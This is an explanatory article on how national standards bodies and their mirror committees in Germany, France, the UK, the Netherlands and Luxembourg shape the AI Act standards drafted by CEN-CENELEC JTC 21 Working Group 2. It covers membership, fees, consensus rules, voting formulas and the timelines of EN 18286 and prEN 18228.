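# National standards bodies and their mirror committees in European AI standardisation: CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 2

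## How national bodies fit into European AI standards

The technical standards that support the European Union's AI Act come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart). Under the national delegation principle, each member country takes part through a national standards body, such as DIN and its electrotechnical partner DKE in Germany, AFNOR in France, BSI in the United Kingdom or NEN in the Netherlands. In each country, a mirror committee of people from firms, public authorities, research and other interested groups follows the European work and agrees the national position. The national body then presents that position at European level and votes accordingly. Companies and associations have no vote.

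### Why the AI Act relies on standards

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Typical examples are hiring software and law enforcement tools. The duties are broad. For instance, a provider must run a quality management system, but the law only outlines what its procedures must contain.

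Since 1985, under the "New Approach", EU lawmakers have deliberately limited legislation of this kind to essential requirements and left the technical content to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications institute ETSI develops at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that its own method meets those requirements.

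The presumption of conformity depends on that reference, and a standard can be on sale for months without it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that CEN and CENELEC approved the first such standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026. National editions followed in July. The legal effect came only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The British announcement of 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" nearly three months before it did so on the Commission's account of the law.

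The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a legal act that asks for standards by a set deadline. It issued the first AI request in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that matched the adopted text. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines of April 2025 and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. These rules now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

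### JTC 21 and Working Group 2

According to CEN-CENELEC's page on JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021, partly on the recommendation of a German standardisation roadmap, and gave its secretariat to Danish Standards. In CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), the committee expected to need its harmonised standards by the end of 2024, although it put the normal development time of a European standard at three to five years. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and had 35 more in progress, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

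JTC 21 has adopted standards on some subjects from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations, but this approach mostly failed for the core of the AI Act. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's quality management article because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall objective. JTC 21 also declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC, as trade unionists reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). European experts therefore had to write these standards themselves, which makes the drafting group's membership more important.

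For three of the central texts that group is Working Group 2 (WG2), "Operational aspects". Its main projects are these:

- EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and gives companies a route to show conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).
- prEN 18228 (the prefix marks a draft) describes how a provider identifies, evaluates and controls the risks that an AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights.
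- prEN 18285 is a framework for conformity assessment, the work of checking whether a system meets the requirements that apply to it.

Under the risk management draft, providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft does not set acceptable levels itself, according to the scope text in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*. The draft also excludes risks to the organisation itself, such as lost revenue, which ordinary corporate risk management would put first.

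### Three levels of work

CEN and CENELEC each have a Technical Board at the top, to which each national member sends one permanent delegate. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the boards create and disband technical committees, allocate their secretariats, appoint their chairs and rule on appeals. Through the boards, the national members also vote on whether to accept a standardisation request from the Commission. The boards have little control over the wording of a standard, though in exceptional cases they may approve limited technical changes to keep a deficient text from being published. Since February 2025 they have left the approval of new projects to the joint committees, according to the training slides in CEN-CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026).

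National delegations take part at the level of the technical committee, here JTC 21, and each country may send up to three delegates to a meeting. In a joint committee, a country's CEN and CENELEC members form a single delegation, so Germany's DIN and DKE cannot take separate positions. The chair and the secretary must set aside their national viewpoints, and neither has a vote. Commission officials attend as observers, as do the four Annex III organisations, the EU-supported bodies that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Observers can join the discussion but cannot vote. JTC 21 decides when a draft is ready to go out for comment and how to deal with each comment it receives.

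Working groups do the drafting. Their members are individual experts whom national bodies appoint "to serve in a personal capacity", which means they take instructions from nobody. An expert whom DIN appoints to WG2 is therefore not Germany's delegate there, casts no German vote, and formally does not represent her employer either. Under the same rule, experts should still know their country's position, so that the group does not produce a draft that the national bodies later reject. An employer or sponsor may still pay for an expert's time, and CEN has experts record their employer, and their sponsor if that is someone else, on the participants' list.

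Organisations with observer status may also appoint experts to a working group, so a consumer or small-business organisation without a vote in JTC 21 can help write the text that the countries will vote on.

### What national delegation means, and what it is not

CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 1* (2024) states the principle as two abilities that every member must have. A member must be able to bring enough representation and expertise into its national committees to "generate a meaningful consensus among all national stakeholders", and it must be able "to convey a national position at European level". CEN and CENELEC each admit only one member per country, and each member has one vote, which it cannot split. If German manufacturers and German consumer groups disagree about a clause, they have to settle the disagreement in Germany, because only one German position will reach the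 ballot.

Unlike CEN and CENELEC, ETSI lets companies join directly and take part in its technical work in their own name. Under the agreement that governs joint bodies of all three organisations, which CEN-CENELEC reproduces, ETSI's own members take part in decisions alongside the national delegations of CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 has no ETSI side, so a multinational software company that wants influence there must go through national bodies or an association with observer status.

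National delegations do not represent governments. A national standards body may be public, semi-public or private, but CEN-CENELEC requires it to be legally independent and neutral between the interests that take part in its work. A ministry can join the mirror committee as one member among several. Governments can also act outside the standards organisations. Once the reference of a harmonised standard is in the Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

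### A firm in Munich wants a clause changed

Suppose a Munich company that sells recruitment software thinks one clause of the risk management draft is unworkable. It cannot ask JTC 21 directly for a vote, so it would go first to DIN. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists NA 043-01-42-02 AK, "Foundational standards and conformity", as the committee responsible for the draft.

The company can apply to take part in that committee. National bodies must share working documents with participants in their mirror committees, but outsiders cannot see them. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that work on current projects is confidential and refers readers who want details to their national body. Once on the committee, the company has to persuade the other German participants. If it succeeds, its objection becomes a German comment and perhaps a reason for Germany to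 vote no.

A company could also have commented from outside the mirror committee during the public enquiry, when national bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. Anyone with an interest may respond, and these bodies must give free access to the draft for that purpose. According to DIN, the German enquiry for prEN 18228 ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, so a company that noticed the clause in December is too late to comment this way.

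Third, the company can offer an employee as an expert for WG2. If DIN appoints her, she can propose new wording directly to the drafters and may help work through the enquiry comments. She still has to convince experts from other countries, and she has no vote. A small company can also take its case to Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation for small firms, which can send its own experts. A trade association with observer status offers a similar route.

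JTC 21 decides what to do with the proposal whichever route it takes, so German support does not guarantee success. Timing can also defeat it. After a positive enquiry vote, the committee may skip the formal vote, which is the final ballot of the national bodies, and go straight to publication, but only if it makes no technical changes. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), where the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version. The clause could therefore remain for one edition even if the company persuades the German mirror committee. If a formal vote does take place, the members can only accept or reject the final text, and Germany must give its reasons if it votes against.

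Going around the committee would not help the company much. The Commission checks whether a standard fits the law, but beyond that it does not consider itself free to interfere in the technical content. DIN cannot simply publish a German alternative either. From the day a European project begins, a "standstill" rule bars members from publishing a new national standard on the same subject without the Technical Board's permission, with narrow exceptions such as an unchanged international standard. The company's remaining option is to ignore the standard, give up the presumption of conformity and prove compliance by its own means.

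### What members must do after adoption

When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, each national body must give it the status of a national standard, normally within six months of its becoming available, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This is why EN 18286 is sold as BS EN 18286 in Britain and as EVS-EN 18286 by the Estonian body EVS. National bodies may translate a European standard, but they may not change its technical content or remove any of the options it gives users.

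The duty normally applies even to countries that voted against the standard, so DIN would have to publish a risk management standard that it had opposed. The only exception is for members outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU and some of its neighbours. If a standard fails when all members' votes are counted but passes when only EEA members' votes are counted, members outside the EEA have to adopt it only if they voted for it.

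CEN and CENELEC each have members from the same 34 countries, in three types that depend on a country's relationship with the EU:

| Type of member | Condition | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | In the EEA | All 27 EU countries, plus Iceland and Norway |
| Red | Outside the EEA, but in the European Free Trade Association or a candidate for EU membership | North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye |
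| Yellow | Has an agreement with the EU and compatible regulation in relevant areas | United Kingdom |

Seven of the 34 countries are not in the EU: Iceland, Norway, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Their national bodies send delegations to JTC 21, appoint experts to WG2 and vote on standards whose main purpose is to support an EU law.

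## National mirror committees in Germany, France, the UK and the Netherlands

National mirror committees debate in advance what their delegations should say in JTC 21, and each national standards body runs its committee under its own rules. Under BSI's *A standard for standards* (2021), the British mirror committee appoints the delegates to the European committee, selects experts for the working groups, turns public responses to a draft into national comments and advises BSI how to vote. German committees have slightly more formal power because, under the rules that DIN (2025) issued for them, the members themselves decide whether to accept or reject a European standard.

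The German, British, Dutch and Luxembourg AI committees follow both JTC 21 and SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, so their members have two sets of drafts to read.

### Who can join

To join a DIN committee, a person needs authorisation from an organisation, usually an employer or an association, and represents that organisation's opinions and interests. If the organisation withdraws the authorisation, the person loses the seat. An engineer from the Munich company would therefore represent her employer in the German committee, which she could not formally do in WG2.

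DIN's rules set a guideline of 21 experts per committee and require a suitable mix of affected interests. The chair and deputy should come from different interest groups. Experts who miss three meetings in a row should lose their place, even if they sent a substitute each time.

An organisation can nominate someone to a BSI committee too, but under BSI's *Nominating Organization Role Description*, BSI assesses the nominee and makes the final decision. Under its *Committee Recruitment Policy*, BSI also checks that the committee stays balanced and tries to settle each application within four weeks. BSI makes public which organisations sit on a committee but keeps the individuals' names confidential to protect them from lobbying and media attention.

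NEN also offers Platform AI, a lighter form of participation than its AI committee. The trade magazine Computable reported that members meet twice a year to hear about new drafts and give advice. They can pass ideas to the committee but have no direct influence on the standards.

### What a seat costs

DIN charges for each expert based on how many committee seats that person holds. According to DIN, one or two seats cost €1,350, three to five cost €2,700, and the scale rises to €16,200 for fifteen or more. DIN's *Angepasstes Finanzierungsmodell* (2024) counts seats on both a joint committee and its subgroups. An employee who sits on both the German AI committee and its conformity subgroup would still pay the lowest rate.

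DIN member companies with up to 2,000 employees get the first two seats free for one expert. For a small firm, this can make joining DIN cheaper than paying the participation fee. On DIN's 2025 scale, a company with 100 employees pays about €788 for membership, and the fee stays below €1,350 up to roughly 280 employees (DIN, 2025). Experts from the public sector and public research institutions, as well as non-commercial consumers, pay nothing for their seats. The list of exemptions does not mention trade unions or digital rights groups.

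In France, some organisations pay no contribution, and companies can count their spending on standardisation towards the research tax credit, according to an AFNOR brochure. AFNOR also gives every new participant a free course in the basics. It reports that small and medium-sized companies make up 24% of the participants across its committees.

Fees are probably not the main obstacle for most organisations. Forum Standaardisatie's *Nederland en standaardisatie kansen benutten* describes many Dutch organisations as lacking the knowledge, time, money and staff to take part. Their managers often know little about standardisation, and any benefit comes years later.

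### From public comments to a national position

BSI usually allows at least 60 days for comments on a European draft at public enquiry. NEN lists its drafts on a comment website and says that a JTC 21 draft on testing the accuracy of computer vision was open there until 11 May 2026. The mirror committee then decides what to do with the responses. BSI reserves the right to withhold some responses from the committee, including abusive ones and those that reflect a campaign by a vested interest.

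The committee has to reach consensus on the national position. BSI (2023) uses the international definition of consensus, which is general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest group. Consensus does not require unanimity. DIN similarly considers a committee to have consensus once nobody maintains a substantiated objection.

If someone maintains an objection, the German minutes must record how the committee tried to resolve it and why that failed. In justified exceptional cases, the members may then vote in writing on the content of a standard. A simple majority of those voting decides, and abstentions do not count. If this also fails, the rules provide for a higher-level board to mediate and, in European ballots, for Germany to abstain.

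Winning over most of the committee may therefore not be enough for the Munich company. A competitor with a well-argued objection could turn a German "no" into an abstention, unless the committee treats the case as exceptional and takes a vote.

Mirror committees also influence WG2 through the experts they nominate. Höhndorf (2023), who was deputy chair of Germany's AI committee, described this process in *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene*. Delegates present the German position at the two or three plenary meetings a year, while experts take their views to working groups that may meet as often as monthly. Höhndorf noted that the experts are formally independent but mostly develop these views at national level beforehand.

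### The DIN and DKE joint committee

Germany has two organisations in this work because the European and international systems each have a separate body for electrical engineering. DIN is the German member of CEN and ISO, and DKE is the German member of their electrical counterparts, CENELEC and IEC. AI falls within the remit of both DIN and DKE. Because Germany sends a single delegation to JTC 21, separate DIN and DKE committees would have to reconcile their positions before every meeting.

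DIN founded its AI committee in January 2018. It became a joint committee with DKE in 2021, the year JTC 21 began. Its number, NA 043-01-42 GA, places it under DIN's standards committee for information technology, and "GA" stands for *Gemeinschaftsausschuss*, or joint committee. By November 2022 it had more than 100 experts, about five times the guideline size in DIN's current rules. The rules allow a larger committee if it informs the board above it.

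A body of that size needs smaller groups for detailed work. DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2 Operational aspects* names the joint committee as the German mirror of WG2, but DIN (2026) lists a subgroup, NA 043-01-42-02 AK "Foundational standards and conformity", as the committee responsible for EN 18286. The same subgroup handles the risk management draft. It must report to the joint committee, but its experts do not need a seat there, so the Munich company could send someone to the subgroup alone.

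The joint committee also proposes new topics for standards. In March 2022 it set up a subgroup on AI quality and testing, which DIN's *KI-Qualität und Prüfverfahren* now lists as dormant.

### The German Standardization Roadmap

The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence began with the federal government's AI strategy of 2018, which included a joint project with DIN under the heading "Setting Standards", according to the foreword of DIN and DKE's *Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* (2021). DIN and DKE developed this first edition with the economy ministry and 300 experts, and the computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster led the steering group. One of the first edition's five main recommendations was for shared data models that would let different companies' AI systems work together, according to DIN's *Recommendations for action of the Standardization Roadmap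 AI*.

The economy ministry then commissioned a second edition. More than 570 experts from industry, research, public authorities and civil society worked on it from January 2022, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, received it in December 2022, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI*. DKE's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization Roadmap* (2022) reports that the second edition identified 116 needs for standards across nine topics and made six main recommendations. Testing and certification was one of the nine topics, but risk management and quality management were not separate topics. The declared aim is a "globally recognized seal of approval for trustworthy technology", according to CEN-CENELEC's *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*.

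According to DIN's *Implementation of Results (Roadmap 2nd edition)* (2023), work on the recommendations began at the launch event in January 2023, for which more than 900 people registered. By May 2023 the joint committee had a temporary group for the recommendations and another for a "criticality matrix", a way of grading AI systems by the harm they could cause. Höhndorf also listed a German technical specification, DIN/TS 92004, with a scheme for identifying risks throughout an AI system's life.

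Besides the German roadmap, CEN-CENELEC names two documents that led to the founding of JTC 21: a reply to the Commission's white paper on AI and a roadmap by a CEN-CENELEC focus group. The German roadmap it refers to must be the first edition, because JTC 21 began 18 months before the second was published.

The German roadmap's link to WG2's three main projects is much weaker:

- **Conformity assessment (prEN 18285)** is the closest match, because the second edition treated testing and certification as a topic of its own. WG2 was already preparing a report on the subject in early May 2023, before the Commission issued its first request. The roadmap may have encouraged this work. However, the second edition dealt at length with the draft AI Act, so both could have taken the idea from the Act.
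- **Risk management (prEN 18228)** resembles the German work on criticality and risk. WG2's early project here was a checklist for managing AI risks, and French participants described a "catalogue of risks", probably the same project, as French-led.
- **Quality management (EN 18286)** has no visible root in the roadmap. In May 2023 JTC 21 still planned to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission later found unsuitable. The European text follows from Article 17 of the Act and from the Commission's request.

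### France

The French government also funded a programme to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable, and put AFNOR in charge of the part on standards, according to Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024). AFNOR had to write a national strategy, involve companies and researchers, and increase French influence. It published its roadmap in March 2021, so both Germany and France had a state-backed plan before JTC 21 existed.

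In October 2022 AFNOR and Hub France IA, an association for the French AI sector, started a 16-month project to interest more organisations in AI standards. Its nine online sessions drew 251 attendances, though some people probably came more than once. Participants rated how much companies that use AI know about standards as nil. AI suppliers worried about the cost of buying and implementing standards, which they thought small firms could hardly afford. Hub France IA concluded that companies, particularly startups and smaller firms, had not set aside resources to prepare for the AI Act.

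Startups can also rely on their association, France Digitale, which has a permanent seat on AFNOR's national commission on AI, the French mirror committee. France Digitale joined a JTC 21 group on the concerns of small firms and startups. AFNOR, France Digitale and the state investment office formed a partnership to bring such firms into the debate, according to ActuIA.

The *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) sets out France's current priorities. France plans to take an active part in JTC 21 and SC 42, bring European ethical principles into international standards and take the lead on sustainability. It wants requirements on transparency, risk management and fundamental rights, partly because these would make French AI products more competitive. The industry minister, Sébastien Martin, argued in the preface that whoever writes standards shapes markets.

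The strategy also sets a target that, by 2030, a strategic standard should take less than twelve months to produce. JTC 21 considered three to five years normal. Meeting the target could be difficult because many of the French experts active in standardisation, across all fields, are close to retirement.

### The United Kingdom

The British committee, ART/1, mirrors JTC 21 and SC 42 and also produces its own British standards. In 2023, BSI counted 118 experts on the committee. They came from large and small companies, universities, government, non-profits and other groups, and no category made up more than 24%. In June 2026, BSI's *ART/1* page listed 110 projects in progress and 45 published documents. BSI says its AI work is primarily international and that the market is particularly interested in standards on risk, safety, bias, governance and management systems.

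The AI Act does not apply inside the UK, but BSI has good reasons to help write the standards that support it. BSI must adopt European standards as a member of CEN and CENELEC, so EN 18286 would have become a British standard even if ART/1 had ignored it. The committee can explain its concerns in a national foreword, but it can only influence the content before the standard is adopted.

BSI's agreement with the British government also makes participation in CEN and CENELEC part of its role as the national standards body. The Act covers providers that sell high-risk systems in the EU wherever they are based, including some British companies. Whether BSI's vote carries the same weight as an EU member's depends on how CEN and CENELEC count the ballot.

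### The Netherlands and Luxembourg

NEN set up its AI committee in February 2019, according to Skipr's *Focusgroep werkt aan Europese standaarden voor AI en big data*. The committee represented the Netherlands in the focus group whose roadmap, like the German roadmap, contributed to the creation of JTC 21. Its full name is now AI & Big Data, and NEN (2024) gives its number as 381420.

In *AI en standaarden*, Tadema (2024) described the Dutch committee as a government adviser on AI ethics who sat on both it and JTC 21. Members agree on the Dutch position on JTC 21's drafts, propose new standards, join the European working groups as experts and represent the country at plenary meetings. The committee had an advisory group, a group on health care and a group on ethics and fundamental rights. Tadema raised a question related to the last group's subject when she asked the audience whether ethical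 and political choices can be separated from technical specifications at all. Algorithm Audit, another member, has published its own free standard for profiling algorithms.

The Dutch committee has also worked on standards beyond those for the AI Act. Computable credits NEN with a large part in ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems. But finding more people for such work may be hard. Forum Standaardisatie reports that Dutch organisations do not expect to do more standardisation, although AI is among the subjects they would choose if they did.

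Luxembourg is a small country with a smaller AI industry than Germany or France, but it supplied the convenor of WG2 in 2023. Its national standards body, ILNAS, has a national commission on AI, ILNAS/NSC 04, which gives local companies and other interested parties access to the work of both JTC 21 and SC 42.

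## How national positions become votes

A mirror committee's position can affect the European text through comments, two ballots and, rarely, an appeal. Comments can change a draft's wording, but votes can only approve or block it.

### From working group to publication

When WG2 finishes a draft, the chair of JTC 21 judges whether the committee has enough consensus to send it to public enquiry. National bodies can object at this stage, before the public has seen the text. If opposition persists, the national delegations can decide by majority, and the committee must record the opposition.

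ETUC reported in December 2025 that the Commission had confirmed the previous month that it would also assess each standard it had requested before the draft went to enquiry. This review can delay a draft. After the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft from another JTC 21 group, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

The enquiry lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for an extension before it starts. Each national body submits its country's comments and votes yes or no, or abstains. While the ballot is open, members may not formally discuss the draft in official meetings or circulate their positions through CEN and CENELEC's official IT tools.

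JTC 21 must then decide how to answer each comment. It can give this work to WG2 but must approve the result. In practice, the project editor proposes an answer to every comment, and participants who disagree can file a "reconsideration request" for discussion at a meeting. This is normally a national body's last chance to change the wording.

If the enquiry vote was positive and JTC 21 has accepted no technical changes, it can decide by simple majority to skip the formal vote. Otherwise the final text goes to a formal vote. JTC 21 may also hold a second enquiry. If that shows no consensus either, the committee should abandon the project or consider a different kind of document, such as a technical specification, which can exist alongside conflicting national standards.

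Under the January 2026 rules, the formal vote lasts eight weeks. Members cannot attach conditions to their votes, and comments on anything other than obvious editorial errors normally wait until the next review. If the text fails, the Technical Board decides what to do next. According to CEN-CENELEC training slides, committees working under CEN's procedures have been able since February 2026 to decide for themselves to request a second formal vote on a harmonised standard.

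A member can also appeal. After a positive formal vote, the Technical Board normally just notes the approval, but it must rule on any appeal that has been lodged.

### The adoption formula

Under the current rules from CEN-CENELEC, a European standard handled by CEN must meet two conditions:

- At least 55% of the votes cast are in favour.
- The countries voting in favour have at least 65% of the combined population of all countries that voted.

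Abstentions do not count towards either figure. The same test applies to the enquiry vote and the formal vote. For standards the Commission has requested, CEN applies the test twice, once to all 34 members and once to the 29 "Blue" members, which are those from the EEA.

CENELEC instead requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes, with fixed weights from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. In a joint committee, the formula depends on which organisation leads the project. WG2's two most advanced texts, EN 18286 and prEN 18228, both went through a CEN enquiry, so CEN's 55% and 65% thresholds apply to them.

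### Could Germany and France block a standard?

Suppose that all 34 members vote on a harmonised standard and only Germany and France oppose it. In CEN's 2026 figures, Germany has 83.5 million people and France 68.5 million. Their total of 152.0 million is 33.3% of the 456.2 million people in the 29 Blue members. The remaining 66.7% is just enough for the standard to pass.

They would need the support of countries with another 7.6 million people, and Austria alone has 9.2 million. The table shows this case and three variations, assuming that every country not mentioned votes in favour.

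| Germany and France vote no, and... | All members: votes in favour | All members: population in favour | Blue members: votes in favour | Blue members: population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody joins them | 32 of 34 | 75.8% | 27 of 29 | 66.7% | Adopted |
| the United Kingdom votes no | 31 of 34 | 64.8% | 27 of 29 | 66.7% | Adopted |
| Austria votes no | 31 of 34 | 74.3% | 26 of 29 | 64.7% | Blue members decide |
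| Poland abstains | 31 of 33 | 74.3% | 26 of 28 | 63.8% | Blue members decide |

A mirror committee that abstains because it cannot agree may help the opponents of a draft. In the last row, Poland abstains, so its 36.6 million people drop out of the calculation and Germany and France's combined share of the remaining population rises above 35%. The same would happen if Italy or Spain abstained.

The 55% condition lets small countries block a standard too. If all 29 Blue members vote, 14 votes against are enough, and the 14 smallest members together have less than 10% of the Blue population.

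Germany and France would be much weaker under the CENELEC formula. Together they hold 58 of the 333 Blue weights, or 17%, but they would need more than 29% to block a standard.

### Votes from outside the EEA

CEN and CENELEC introduced the double count to comply with Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which amended the EU's standardisation law. It reserves the main decisions on Commission-requested standards to the national bodies of EU and EEA countries. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, these decisions include:

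- accepting or refusing a standardisation request
- accepting new projects needed to fulfil it
- adopting, revising and withdrawing the resulting standards.

Members outside the EEA still vote on all these matters, but the Blue members have the final say. The standard passes if the Blue count is positive, even if the count of all members is negative. It fails if both counts are negative.

If all members together approve a text but the Blue members do not, the result is "pending". JTC 21 then has two weeks to discuss it and advise the Technical Board. If the Board cannot reach consensus, its Blue members decide by weighted vote. In the Austrian example, the standard would fail in that vote unless someone changed position or abstained. After an enquiry, CEN and CENELEC recommend the simpler course of keeping the formal vote and awaiting its result.

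The United Kingdom accounts for 11% of the population when all members are counted, slightly more than France. But BSI's vote can neither get a harmonised standard approved against the Blue members nor block one that they support. At most, it can help make a result pending and force a discussion.

BSI's vote can still matter to BSI itself. In the table's second row, the standard fails among all members and passes only on the Blue count. Germany and France would have to adopt it despite voting against it, while BSI would not. Norway and Iceland are outside the EU, but their votes count in full because they are in the EEA.

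### Publication without a formal vote

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the CEN and CENELEC Technical Boards agreed to let JTC 21 publish the delayed AI standards without a formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. JTC 21 can then deal with the comments in the next version. Under the usual rules, it would have had to evaluate the comments first and hold a formal vote if it accepted a technical change.

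Under this shortcut, national bodies no longer get a second vote on the text, and a comment sent with a "yes" can no longer improve the first edition. Before October 2025, a mirror committee that broadly liked a draft could vote in favour and expect JTC 21 to consider its corrections before publication. Now, a committee that considers a correction essential has good reason to vote no.

The Boards had already limited what national bodies could propose. On 30 September they postponed the registration of new JTC 21 projects not linked to the Commission's request until the requested standards had completed their enquiries, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also created small drafting groups for six late drafts. Some experts in the working groups objected to the Boards' decisions, and JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation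 plan meant to take their concerns into account.

CEN-CENELEC defended the October package as an "exceptional and temporary measure" to make the standards available by the end of 2026. It said the enquiry would remain open to all members and interested parties, and JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. The Commission supported the decision and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

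The matter was urgent because the original deadlines had passed and companies needed something to work with. But a revised edition has to go through its own enquiry, and until it appears, companies would base their compliance on a text with known objections.

Part of the measure is becoming permanent. From early 2027, direct publication after a positive enquiry will be the default for all new European standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. If a committee does not respond within six weeks of the enquiry, publication will go ahead. The permanent rule protects national bodies better than the AI shortcut, because the committee must consider all comments before publication and hold a formal vote if it agrees to technical changes. But from late 2026, that vote will last four weeks instead of eight.

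### EN 18286: rejected, then approved

The quality management standard was the first of the requested AI standards to reach public enquiry. JTC 21 approved the project in October 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. WG2 agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the Boards' meeting began. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

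The national bodies rejected the draft. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft drew 1,288 comments and missed both the required share of votes and the required share of population. More than 45% of the votes cast must therefore have been against it, from countries with more than 35% of the voting population. If all 29 Blue members voted, at least 14 opposed the draft, which nobody in WG2 had opposed three months earlier.

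This is possible because WG2's experts do not represent their countries. The new shortcut may also have encouraged some national bodies to vote no, since a positive result would have allowed publication with their comments unresolved. The public record does not include their reasons, and they may equally have found the draft too weak.

Because the vote was negative, JTC 21 could not use the shortcut. The project editor proposed answers to the comments, and a five-day meeting in London was scheduled for 2–6 March to deal with requests for reconsideration. The scope of the enquiry draft covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, and the final scope adds that the standard is primarily for those supplying high-risk systems.

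The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC announced the approval that month. They have not published the size of the majority or how individual countries voted. National bodies kept this second vote, and the chance to change the first edition, only because they had rejected the draft.

Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July, about a month after the vote closed. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

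German readers also had a timing problem. DIN issued the draft in English only on 7 November 2025 (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). It released a version with a German translation on 20 February 2026 and accepted comments until 20 April (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European enquiry had closed four weeks before the translation appeared. If the formal vote lasted the usual eight weeks, it opened around 16 April, before the German comment period had ended. Late comments could still influence Germany's vote but could not change the text.

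### prEN 18228: still a draft

The risk management standard has taken longer. WG2 worked through more than 400 reconsideration requests and finished its draft in December 2025. The draft then went to the Commission and reached public enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards. The quality management draft had gone from agreement in WG2 to enquiry in 16 days.

| Step | EN 18286 | prEN 18228 |
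|---|---|---|
| WG2 completes the draft | 14 October 2025 | December 2025 |
| Enquiry begins | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Enquiry result | Rejected | No published result |
| Formal vote | Closed 11 June 2026, approved | None recorded |
| Publication | July 2026 | Planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Reference in the Official Journal | October 2026 | None |

Even with the maximum extension, the European enquiry would have closed in August 2026. The German comment period began only in September, so it probably came too late for Germany's enquiry vote. The Munich company's comments could still have helped DIN argue for changes while JTC 21 was dealing with the enquiry comments.

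If the enquiry result was positive, JTC 21 can publish the draft and leave the comments for the next version. If it was negative, the draft needs more work and a formal vote, which would probably last only four weeks under the new timetable. The planned publication date allows time for either, but it is only an estimate. The catalogue listed 4 August as the publication date for EN 18286, which came out in July.

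### ISO/IEC 42001 and the missing national positions

National bodies also voted on ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard that the Commission had found unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 proposed adopting it unchanged as a European standard, and the enquiry ran from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. For nine weeks, mirror committees had both this text and the draft of EN 18286 to consider.

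ETUC explained that ISO/IEC 42001 was not intended to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because EN 18286 would fill that role. A company may still want to use both, and the enquiry draft of EN 18286 included an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A vote to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 therefore did not contradict the Commission's view of it.

If CEN treated the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as work outside the Commission's request, non-EEA votes carried more weight than they did for EN 18286. Under the ordinary rules, CEN first counts the votes of all members, and counts the Blue members separately only if the first count fails. Opposition from Germany, France and Austria would then not be enough to block adoption, and votes from BSI or the Turkish member could help to carry a standard that the Blue members alone would reject. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of major JTC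 21 standards does not show a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 among those already published.

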